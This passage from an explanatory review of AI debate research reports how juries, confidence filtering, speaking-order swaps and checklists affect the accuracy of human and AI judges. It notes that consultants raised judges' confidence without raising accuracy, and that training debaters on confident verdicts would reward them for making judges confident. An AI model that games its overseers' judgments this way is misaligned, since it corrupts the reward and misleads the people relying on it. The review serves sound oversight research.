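| Three people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
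| Small groups of people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted votes | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied AI judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The gains in the first two rows were significant, but the members of each group never voted together. The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate in the other experiments, so the result doesn't independently confirm that debate works. Weighting votes by confidence produced the correct verdict in two more groups than simple majority voting did, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

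The gain of 19 points also overstates the benefit of voting. The 216 people in these groups improved by 13 points as individuals. A majority vote amplifies its members' leaning, so it lowered the score before the debate, when most were wrong, and raised it afterwards, when most were right. A developer who uses a jury cares about the final score of 65.3%, which would still be a very noisy reward.

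People's accuracy stayed about the same after they talked to one another, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Voting didn't significantly help the AI judges, and neither did increasing the panel from three judges to seven. All the voting panels consisted of copies of one model, and in half the panels most judges were instructed to hold the false belief. In those panels, voting preserved the majority's mistake, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted for judges who share a bias. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44% during the discussion, mainly because of panels in which most judges had started with the true belief.

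The copies also tended to follow the majority. In groups of seven, minority judges given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those given the false belief adopted the correct answer only 8.6% of the time. Among seven varied judges the pattern reversed, to 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised the panel's accuracy by six points. The varied panels mixed five models and gave the judges different personas, such as a religion and a political affiliation, so we can't tell which kind of variety mattered. The researchers also didn't test voting by varied panels, the remedy the theory most directly supports.

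Even different models may make the same mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence, and the outputs of models with similar training data are likely to be correlated.

### Using only confident verdicts

Another remedy is to discard verdicts in which the judge has little confidence. On the science questions, people were right 61% of the time overall, 74% when they were at least 75% confident, and 75% when they were at least 85% confident. The 85% threshold kept only 28% of the verdicts. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger relationship between confidence and accuracy on QuALITY, where judges could rely on verified quotations.

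In the detective stories, however, judges who gave the highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the side with the altered style. Confidence seems to be useful when the judge has something reliable to check, but developers would need to test this for each kind of task. Training debaters only on confident verdicts would also reward them for making judges confident, and the consultants did that without making judges more accurate.

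### Changing the order and guiding the judge

Swapping the speaking order is easy, and several studies already do it to keep order from distorting their results, but it doesn't make the judge any better at recognising a good reply. If a judge that always chooses the first speaker sees each debate in both orders, each side wins once, so the debaters gain nothing from the judge's habit but also learn nothing about the truth. A developer could at least notice the conflict and discard both verdicts. The researchers presented the science debates in both orders but didn't test whether this made the verdicts more accurate.

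Liu and colleagues propose giving the judge a checklist for assessing the evidence, the logic and the responses to counterarguments before reaching a verdict. They cite research on courts, where such aids have made decisions more consistent from one judge to another. In debate, consistent verdicts could still be wrong, because judges can all make the same mistake. A checklist might still help judges who read a critique and take the critic's word for it, if they had to test the claim before voting. Nobody has yet compared debate verdicts with and without a checklist.

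Other proposals try to measure the judge's errors so that developers can correct for them. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, suggests modelling verdicts with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell true from false from their tendency to say "true". A judge who accepts too much can apply a stricter standard, but one who can't tell a good reply from a bad one needs better evidence or help with checking it. The post also suggests building known human biases into the adversarial training of debaters, to find out which arguments exploit them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the weighting of judges' responses among its open research problems. Responses could be weighted by confidence, but in the detective stories this would have given extra weight to judges who were wrong more often than not.
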